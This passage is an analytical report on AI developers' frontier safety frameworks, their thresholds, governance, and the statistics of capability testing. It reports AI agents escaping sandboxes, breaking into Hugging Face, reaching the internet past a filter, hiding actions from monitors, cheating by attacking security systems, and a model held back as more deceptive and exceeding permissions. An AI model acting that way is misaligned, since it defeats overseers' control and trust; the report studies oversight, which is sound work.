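Anthropic makes it harder to quietly use competitors as an excuse for taking risks. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose the same risk anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report. If Anthropic also thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

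Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's wording may have the same effect, though it doesn't mention rivals. If another company's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model does not "uniquely" enable it, so one careless release elsewhere could free Meta from its promise to stop.

### Levels in words and levels in numbers

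A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches the Critical level if, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

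The main advantage of these levels is that they come close to describing what people fear. But somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be. Two experts could read the same test results correctly and still disagree about whether the model has reached a level.

In August 2025 xAI set numerical limits for its models. One was based on MASK, a public benchmark of honesty. Testers ask a model neutral questions to learn what it takes to be true, then pressure it to say something else and count how often it does. xAI said it would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on MASK was "less than 1 out of 2". It also required that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests about weapons and similar dangers.

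These thresholds are precise, but they are only loosely connected to the harm. Anyone with access to the model can run the public questions and compare the result with one half. But xAI used this number to manage the risk of people losing control of an AI system, and it is hard to see why that risk would be acceptable in a model that lies under pressure 49% of the time. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the model can evade control. The 1-in-20 limit has a similar gap, because it tests whether the model refuses, and a model that refuses reliably may still have the dangerous knowledge.

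Anthropic defines its automated-research threshold partly in numbers. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

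Doubling has an exact meaning here. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and get 3 times as much out of each unit, so that their effective resources grow by a factor of $g = 9$. Progress at $m$ times the normal pace then means growth by

$$g^m$$

in one year. For $m = 2$ this is $9^2 = 81$, the figure in Anthropic's own example. It is not 18, because two normal years multiply. Doubling the researchers' productivity may not be enough to reach it, since twice the input does not necessarily give twice the progress.

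The "normal" pace of progress is hard to measure. Anthropic compares the current pace with what it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research, and also with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Nobody can observe the first baseline because AI is already helping, so the threshold of twice the normal pace depends on an estimate.

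OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement can also be reached by meeting a numerical test, but the test requires far more acceleration than Anthropic's. AI would have to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. If the two companies' baselines were roughly equal, a threefold acceleration would meet Anthropic's condition on speed but not OpenAI's. OpenAI promises a halt at its higher level, while Anthropic mostly promises further work at its lower one.

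A developer can also specify a number in its response, such as how many days it will wait. At the end of November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days. The promise applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to measure a capability first, and staff can easily check whether 14 days have passed. But Amodei made it in a blog post, so the rules for changing Anthropic's policy may not cover it.

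### Who decides and who can rewrite the promise

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They also propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic can weaken the policy without advance notice but not secretly, because it must publish the new text and a list of differences by the day the changes take effect.

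Anthropic has changed its policy often. It published versions 3.0 to 3.4 between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and revised the automated-research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July revision, a dramatic speedup from AI tools does not count if other factors slow research enough that the overall pace stays constant or falls. Anthropic gave its reasons and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, it redefined the threshold as it was approaching it, and outsiders had no vote. The new definition did not put the threshold out of reach. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in November that it had met it.

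OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and management makes the decisions. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These reviews could catch problems earlier than a single test before launch. But OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear which ones must be.

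Google has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. The latest adds a section on governance and, in some areas, a second kind of level called Tracked Capability Levels. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new text an improvement overall but the governance section thin, and says the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

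### What outsiders can check

Anthropic promises to produce a risk report every three to six months and to note every redaction in the public version. At least 200 employees must receive the full text. Anthropic must also arrange an outside review whenever a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's redactions would keep readers from judging the risk themselves. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and needs the trust's approval. The reviewer may publish criticism but not confidential information.

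METR's work in 2026 is the best test so far of what such a review can find. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and other unpublished data. The public report had put the acceleration below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

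With the growth rates in Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean that effective resources grew about 76-fold in a year, against the 81-fold needed. Because the baseline is an estimate, that difference is too small to be conclusive. Still, METR could see how close the call was, unlike a reader who knew only "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to Zinner, the withheld material included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its November declaration partly on what it expected from such models, so outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for those expectations.

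Anthropic also sets public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, some of which are easier to check. In February 2026 it aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October. The deadline and standard of comparison made it hard to claim success for a vague effort, but Anthropic made the comparison itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, describes the roadmaps and risk reports as valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on self-reporting.

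Google leaves more to its own discretion. On its *Frontier Safety* page, Google DeepMind describes involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". Laws in California and the European Union now require some disclosure, and OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with them.

### How graders have scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted every best practice already found in the frameworks would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specified the capability levels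 at which they would pause development.

That last finding seems to contradict METR's finding that eight frameworks include conditions for halting development. The findings probably differ because METR checked whether a framework contained such conditions, while SaferAI graded how well it specified them. A company can promise to stop if its safeguards are inadequate without saying at what level of capability it would stop.

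The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, instead had a panel of experts grade eight companies for its winter 2025 AI Safety Index. The panel used 35 indicators, only some of which concerned the companies' frameworks, and no company scored above C+. Both exercises came before the 2026 versions of the frameworks. Both also graded companies largely on what they had written or disclosed, so a high score would not show that a company was likely to keep its promises.

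### Which promises are credible

A promise is credible if the developer can keep it, would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, and would probably be found out if it broke it. To discover a breach, outsiders must learn both that the model reached the threshold and that the developer did not respond as promised. Suppose they have a 60 per cent chance of learning the first and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance of learning the second. The chance of discovery is then 30 per cent, which is the break-even point in the earlier example, where the delay costs $300 million and a known breach costs $1 billion. If vaguer wording lowers the first chance to 40 per cent, the chance of discovery falls to 20 per cent, and the developer expects to gain by breaking its promise.

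OpenAI's promise to halt at its Critical threshold is the strongest on paper. The company is able to stop a training run, but halting would be very expensive, and OpenAI itself decides whether a model is Critical and which safeguards are enough. The promise is most credible to employees who can see the test results and would object if the company broke it, and least credible to people who see only the announcement.

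Anthropic's plans for its own work are easier to believe than its promises to delay, partly because it chose goals that it expected to achieve. Missing a published goal would be embarrassing, and meeting one is much less burdensome than a long pause. The promises to delay depend on whether Anthropic still has a significant lead, which it judges itself, using information about rivals that outsiders mostly lack.

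Google can withhold a model as easily as the others can, but an outsider would struggle to show that an internal body had accepted too weak a safety case. Meta cannot withdraw published weights, so its ability to respond depends on how it releases a model. It is also hard to check whether a model has reached Meta's threshold, because an outsider would have to show that no other tool enabled the same attack.

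xAI's limit on dishonesty does best on visibility. Keeping it may also be cheap, since the company can train a model to give more honest answers on this kind of test. People could therefore reasonably believe that xAI would keep this promise and still doubt that it makes a dangerous model less likely to be released.

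## What did developers do when a threshold came near?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced four times that a model had reached one of their thresholds, or that they could not rule this out. They added safeguards each time but reported a delay only once, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 2026, OpenAI also held back work three times mainly because of a security incident or a failed test of a model's behaviour. Those three cases give some idea of what OpenAI does when no published threshold requires it to act.

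| Date | Models | What prompted the response | Response | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Possible biological and chemical threshold | Stronger safeguards at release | None |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Possible High level in biology | Stronger safeguards at release | None |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Possible High level in cybersecurity | Stronger safeguards at release | None |
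| July and August 2026 | OpenAI's latest models | Break-in at Hugging Face | Pause in some training | Two weeks |
| August and September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Possible, then confirmed, Critical level in cybersecurity | Pause in work below a new security standard, then limited release | Total not published |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Pause in training and internal use | 11 days |
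| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed alignment tests | No October release | Still held back in mid-November |

### Three thresholds without a reported delay

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These had to stop users from getting around the model's refusals and thieves from copying its weights. Anthropic activated them on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. According to Karnofsky, who had joined the company by then, Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

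Earlier that month, just before the promise fell due, Anthropic had made the security half of the standard easier to meet. Its revised policy no longer required ASL-3 to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the systems that handle the weights. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thought Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without its most ambitious new controls. If the first group was right, Anthropic avoided missing its own standard by changing it, whereas if the second was right, it only clarified the text.

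OpenAI gave the public more warning. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, it described the safeguards, tests and security controls it was preparing, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it applied them to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. This was also a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

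The High level in cybersecurity followed a similar course. On 10 December 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach it, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It gave this warning because its models' abilities had risen markedly, particularly as they became able to work by themselves for longer. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*, OpenAI's preparations included monitoring, attacks by its own testers and special access for people who defend computer systems. Eight weeks after the warning, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity.

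To their credit, the companies in all three cases added safeguards when they suspected that a model was dangerous, without waiting for proof. But a company whose safeguards are ready loses little by declaring that a model may need them. These cases are therefore good evidence that developers can prepare for a threshold, but weak evidence that they would accept a long delay if their safeguards weren't ready.

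### GPT-6 Astra

Astra was a harder test because OpenAI had promised safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, and many of the company's research systems did not yet have them.

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. It also introduced stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the company's framework.

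Eleven days later, a significant number of projects were still waiting to meet the new standard, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, was also on hold until the company restarted it on 28 August.

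OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, but it is unclear how much of the pause was due to the threshold. On 18 August the company gave two reasons for slowing down: the early results for Astra, and a July incident in which its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September OpenAI described the two weeks simply as a pause after the incident. The measures that clearly followed from the threshold were narrower, and included pausing Astra work that fell below the new standard and requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, even outside training and tests.

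By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it against a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control.

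In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It began releasing the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. This restriction also stopped some businesses and agencies from using Astra to find their own security weaknesses, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

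The evidence that the safeguards worked was less conclusive than the evidence of danger. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some attempts still got past the refusals, so OpenAI also relied on separate filters and on monitoring users. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The results were mixed, and OpenAI alone decided that the overall risk was low enough.

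OpenAI seems to have kept its promise as written. Its framework calls for a halt at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI published a list of controls on the day it raised the possibility, and continued only the work that met them. By the time it confirmed the level, it had finished the safeguards it considered necessary, so the confirmation caused no further halt. Outsiders cannot tell how long Astra's release was delayed, because OpenAI had not published a release date.

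### Pauses that no threshold required

The break-in at Hugging Face came from a kind of work that OpenAI's thresholds did not yet cover. The model mainly responsible, called Internal Model 1, was a research model that the company never intended to release, so OpenAI's promises about release did not apply. Its promise of safeguards during development did not apply either, because it had not yet declared any model Critical.

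After the incident, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code and reviewed the other projects one by one. The incident was not isolated. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in the three weeks before the Astra announcement, all with safeguards deliberately lowered.

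Better monitoring might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their restricted environment. That was more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems, which would have been ample time to stop them. However, the replay was an easier test than a new attack, because OpenAI designed the system after learning from the incident.

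OpenAI had another chance to use this system on 20 September, when a research model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. The model found a weakness in the filter that should have kept it offline and used that weakness to question an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected an automatic shutdown, but it did not happen. This caused confusion, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

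A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule for such alerts. If the system found a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI has not said whether it gave the September alert the top priority that the rule covers, but the rule seems meant for events like a model reaching the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. If the rule applied, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours in the first known emergency after publishing it. The rule was a public statement of what the company would do after a warning, though not a commitment tied to a capability threshold.

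OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI cut its research systems off from the live internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape, move between systems and get online. OpenAI fixed these and said it had found no trivial way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. It did not rule out that future models would find another way out.

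OpenAI resumed training more than three weeks before it announced this on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had not promised a minimum length for the pause, and it decided for itself when the fixes were good enough.

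The third case was a product decision. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes did more than it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. In mid-November OpenAI was still citing it as a model it had held back.

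OpenAI has not published this bar. Its framework sets levels for dangerous abilities but not for how often a model may exceed its instructions or misreport what it has done, so outsiders had no published number they could use to show that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. OpenAI still gave up a planned launch, perhaps because an unreliable model is also a poor product. The framework may also have played a part, because OpenAI now counts good alignment among the safeguards that a Critical model needs.

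### Did the promises lead to early preparation?

The most direct evidence comes from Karnofsky, who began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy and joined full-time in January 2025. When Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, he wrote that the old one had led the company to build much stronger defences against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. He believed that Anthropic would not have built defences this strong without the policy or something very like it.

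The defences rely partly on Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's researchers prioritised them largely because of pressure from the policy. Engineers also had to build the filters into the company's products and make them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who should get an exemption. Companies that sell access to Claude had to apply the same rules. These people had different managers and priorities, and many were busy with other things. The policy made it clear to all of them that the company wanted this done, and the Responsible Scaling Officer kept track of decisions that might get in the way.

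In the earlier calculation, a developer prepares because it expects somebody to enforce a pause. Karnofsky instead thinks most of the effect came from everybody at Anthropic knowing that its leaders had publicly declared a goal and that missing it would be embarrassing. A promise could work this way even if few employees believed the company would really stop training. The promise also kept working after Anthropic activated the safeguards. When someone suggested loosening them, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

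Karnofsky is less positive about security. The policy led Anthropic to hire more people and to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes a large file of weights harder to steal. He thinks the extra capacity was useful, but suspects the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. The policy directed effort toward the thefts it named, whether or not they were the most urgent problem.

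More distant thresholds had even less effect. The next security level would have required Anthropic to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers. Its leaders thought models might reach the abilities that triggered this requirement within two years, but Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development or slowing it almost to a halt. Staff could try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope for more time, but without the urgency of the earlier work. This fits the calculation, in which preparation that is unlikely to succeed isn't worthwhile even if enforcement is certain.

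Karnofsky's testimony as an insider deserves some weight, because few outsiders could have seen why a research team chose one project over another. He also gives details that someone inside the company could contradict, and admits that he is unsure whether the jailbreak defences were worth the effort. But he helped invent these policies, works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has reasons to believe that the policy achieved something. He was also arguing for replacing it, so his praise for it is more convincing than his criticism, because the praise weakened his case.

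OpenAI's public record is less detailed but fits the same pattern. It described its biology safeguards a month before it first needed them and its cybersecurity safeguards two months before. It then strengthened the cybersecurity safeguards with each launch from February. It applied the strictest controls to its research systems only after the July break-in and the warning about Astra. OpenAI's promises may explain why safeguards were ready where a promise was about to require them but late where the relevant threshold still seemed far off. But a company also has commercial reasons to protect a product that millions of people will use before it protects its own laboratory.

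### Evidence of enforcement

Anthropic and OpenAI made the final decisions in all of these cases. No outside body ordered a pause or imposed a safeguard, so the cases are mainly evidence about whether companies hold themselves to their promises. Only in the Astra case did a company do so and, by its own account, give up a lot.

Even four costly promises, all kept, would leave much uncertain. Suppose a developer would break its promise on 30 per cent of such occasions. If the occasions were independent, it would still keep its word four times in a row with a probability of

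$$0.7^4 \approx 24\%.$$

If Astra is the only case where keeping a promise meant giving something up, a developer that breaks 30 per cent of such promises would still have had a 70 per cent chance of keeping its word. One kept promise therefore does little to distinguish a reliable developer from an unreliable one.

The promises that developers had to act on are also not a representative sample of those they made. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, before its most demanding thresholds arrived. If companies tend to withdraw the promises they expect to find too burdensome, the remaining ones will have a good record even if the companies would have broken the others. Karnofsky wrote that month that he did not believe such a policy would make any leading AI company unilaterally slow down by a significant amount. OpenAI's slowdown in August is the best evidence against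 his view, but it lasted only weeks, and the company had another strong reason to slow down after the break-in at Hugging Face.

That other reason makes it hard to say what the threshold contributed. OpenAI might have tightened security just as much in August 2026 without its framework, since it had already stopped some research in July, and it stopped training again in September although no threshold required it. The framework probably made the response to Astra quicker, because OpenAI had defined Critical long before and announced new controls the day after it concluded that the definition might apply. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI can also act without a published threshold.

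Comparing safeguards within one company gives slightly better evidence of whether a promise redirected effort. Anthropic built its strongest filters for the few dangerous uses its policy named, and Karnofsky wonders whether moderate protection across more subjects would have been better. We would expect this imbalance if the promise had redirected effort, but Anthropic named those uses because it thought them especially dangerous, so it might have guarded against them first anyway.

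## What does measurement error do to a threshold?

Each time Anthropic or OpenAI announced in 2025 and 2026 that a model might have reached a threshold, it first acted because it could not rule this out. That kind of doubt remains even if everyone tests honestly and no model hides what it can do. It can lead to a miss, where a model has reached the threshold but its reading stays below, or a false alarm, where a harmless model sets off a response. Unless developers improve the test, they can usually make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common.

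### Setting an alert line

Suppose a threshold is 50 per cent success at some kind of dangerous task, and the developer tests its model on 100 such tasks chosen at random. If the model's true success rate is $p$ and there are $n$ tasks, the typical random error in the score, called the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model with a true level of 55 per cent, this comes to about 5 percentage points, so the model is only one standard error above the threshold. A score falls more than one standard error below the true level about 16 per cent of the time, which means that roughly one test in six would miss this model. (These figures come from a smooth bell curve. Counting whole tasks changes them by up to four points and turns the 16 per cent into 13.)

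A model whose true score is exactly 50 per cent would test below the threshold about half the time, however many tasks the developer added. To catch it reliably, the developer needs a lower alert line. With the line at 42 per cent, the test would miss that model only about 5 per cent of the time, but it would also flag a harmless model with a true score of 40 per cent about a third of the time.

That is acceptable if the alert only leads to a better test. With 400 new tasks, the standard error halves. The developer could then put the line at 46 per cent and still miss a model at 50 per cent only 5 per cent of the time, while a model at 40 per cent would reach the line less than once in a hundred tests.

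If no better test is available, the right line depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose the developer thinks its model is equally likely to be at 40 or 50 per cent and has only the first 100 tasks. The line at 42 is the best choice if a miss does about 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a miss does 100 times as much harm, the best line is at about 33 per cent, but even the harmless model would cross it nine times out of ten, so the developer might as well skip the test and add the safeguards.

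*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's policy and argued for a wider safety buffer at the higher levels, so that a developer would apply the stricter rules even when its estimate of the risk was below the usual line. It also argued that whoever claims a model is safe should bear the burden of proof. The arithmetic supports a wider buffer where a miss would be catastrophic, but it also shows that if the buffer is very wide, the stricter rules will apply almost regardless of the test result.

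### What more tasks can cure

Using more tasks reduces noise but not bias. The next table compares two tests of the same model, whose true level is again 55 per cent. In the first, the testers bring out its full ability. In the second, weak elicitation lowers its long-run average score by 8 points, to 47 per cent.

| Number of tasks | Chance of a miss with full elicitation | Chance of a miss with weak elicitation |
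|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 62% |
| 100 | 16% | 73% |
| 400 | 2% | 89% |
| 1,600 | Under 0.01% | 99% |

If weak elicitation puts a model's expected score below the threshold when its true capability is above it, a larger test is more likely to give the wrong answer, because it reduces the random error that would sometimes have lifted the score above the threshold.

An alert line gives some protection against bias, but a developer can easily lose that protection by raising the line when the score becomes more precise. With 100 tasks and a line at 42, the weakly elicited model would score below the line about 16 per cent of the time. With 400 tasks and the line raised to 46, it would do so about 34 per cent of the time. The gap between the alert line and the threshold therefore has to allow for bias as well as noise, and the standard error measures only the noise.

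Repeating the same tasks is also less useful than adding new ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model behaves like this on the 100 tasks in the example, with even odds on the mixed ones, running each task six times cuts the standard error only from 5 points to about 4.2. Running 600 different tasks once each would cut it to about 2. Most of the error comes from which tasks the testers chose, and repeating those tasks doesn't reduce that error.

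Even 600 different tasks won't help if they all differ from the real danger in the same way. Kasirzadeh uses two terms from social science, calling a measure reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure. A written biology test may rank models very consistently without showing whether any of them could help a beginner in a laboratory.

### What error does to the reason to prepare

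In the earlier example, a developer thought its next model was 80 per cent likely to reach a threshold. Preparing safeguards would cost it 30, and a pause would cost 100. With exact measurement, it prepared if it thought the chance of enforcement was above 37.5 per cent.

Now suppose that the test misses one crossing in five. The chance that an unprepared developer reaches the threshold and the test shows it is only $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64$ per cent, so preparation pays only if

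$$q > \frac{30}{0.64 \times 100} \approx 47\%.$$

This matters most to a developer whose belief lies between the old figure and the new one. A developer that put the chance of enforcement at 40 per cent used to prepare, so it never released a dangerous model without safeguards. Now it doesn't prepare, and if its estimate is right, it has to pause about 26 per cent of the time and releases a dangerous model without safeguards about 54 per cent of the time. The test's errors directly cause only some of those releases. The rest happen because the developer didn't prepare, expecting a fair chance of avoiding a pause.

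False alarms can have the opposite effect. Suppose the test also flags a third of harmless models. A developer with its safeguards ready can go ahead anyway, so it loses nothing more from a false alarm. An unprepared developer may have to pause for a harmless model. That gives it another reason to prepare, and the belief required falls to about 42 per cent.

They harm the incentive when they stop developers who have prepared as well. Reviewers might, for example, wrongly reject sound safeguards one time in five. A developer could then spend the 30 and still have to pause. Let $m$ be the chance of missing a dangerous model, $f$ the chance of flagging a harmless one and $r$ the chance of rejecting sound safeguards. With the earlier symbols, where $h$ is the chance of reaching the threshold, $c$ the cost of preparing and $D$ the cost of a pause, the condition becomes

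$$q > \frac{c}{\left[h(1-m)+(1-h)f\right](1-r)\,D}.$$

| Errors in the tests | Belief in enforcement needed before preparation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| One crossing in five missed | 47% |
| The same, and a third of harmless models flagged | 42% |
| The same, and one in five sets of sound safeguards rejected | 53% |

As $r$ approaches 1, the condition becomes impossible to meet, because every alarm stops the developer no matter what it has done. A promise to stop at a given level regardless of safeguards has the same effect.

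The calculation treats the belief in enforcement as fixed, so it probably understates the harm from false alarms. Managers who have paused twice for models that turned out to be harmless may resist a third pause, and their staff will notice. A small fall in that belief could cancel the gain from 47 to 42 per cent. The calculation also leaves out what false alarms make developers pay for safeguards they did not need.

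### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Three measures that developers might use near real thresholds have much larger errors than the invented test. The first directly tests whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

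The trial mainly measured how many people would complete the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). AI may still have made a difference that the trial was unlikely to detect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people succeeded that, by their later estimate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

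By a standard approximation, a trial with success rates this low would need about 440 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. That is almost six times as many as took part in this one, and each would have to spend weeks in a laboratory.

Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a developer had set its threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success, it could not tell from this result whether the model had reached the threshold, because the interval includes a slight disadvantage, no effect and a doubling. A threefold improvement does look unlikely. The pooled analysis is also weaker evidence than the planned comparison, because the researchers chose it after seeing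 the results.

A larger trial would have narrowed the interval but not removed the likely biases. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image to the models, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. A more skilled user might have got further. But people who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so someone starting from nothing would face obstacles that the participants did not.

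A trial can also give the best available answer about a model too late, when its developer is already deciding whether to release a newer one. Hong and colleagues' trial began in June 2025, and GPT-5 came out on its 28th day. By the time they published their results in February 2026, the developers had moved on to newer models.

### A score beyond the range of the test

METR's time horizon is much quicker to measure. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and for most of them it has paid human experts to find out how long they take. It then fits a curve to the model's results. If $t$ is the time that a human needs, the curve can be written as

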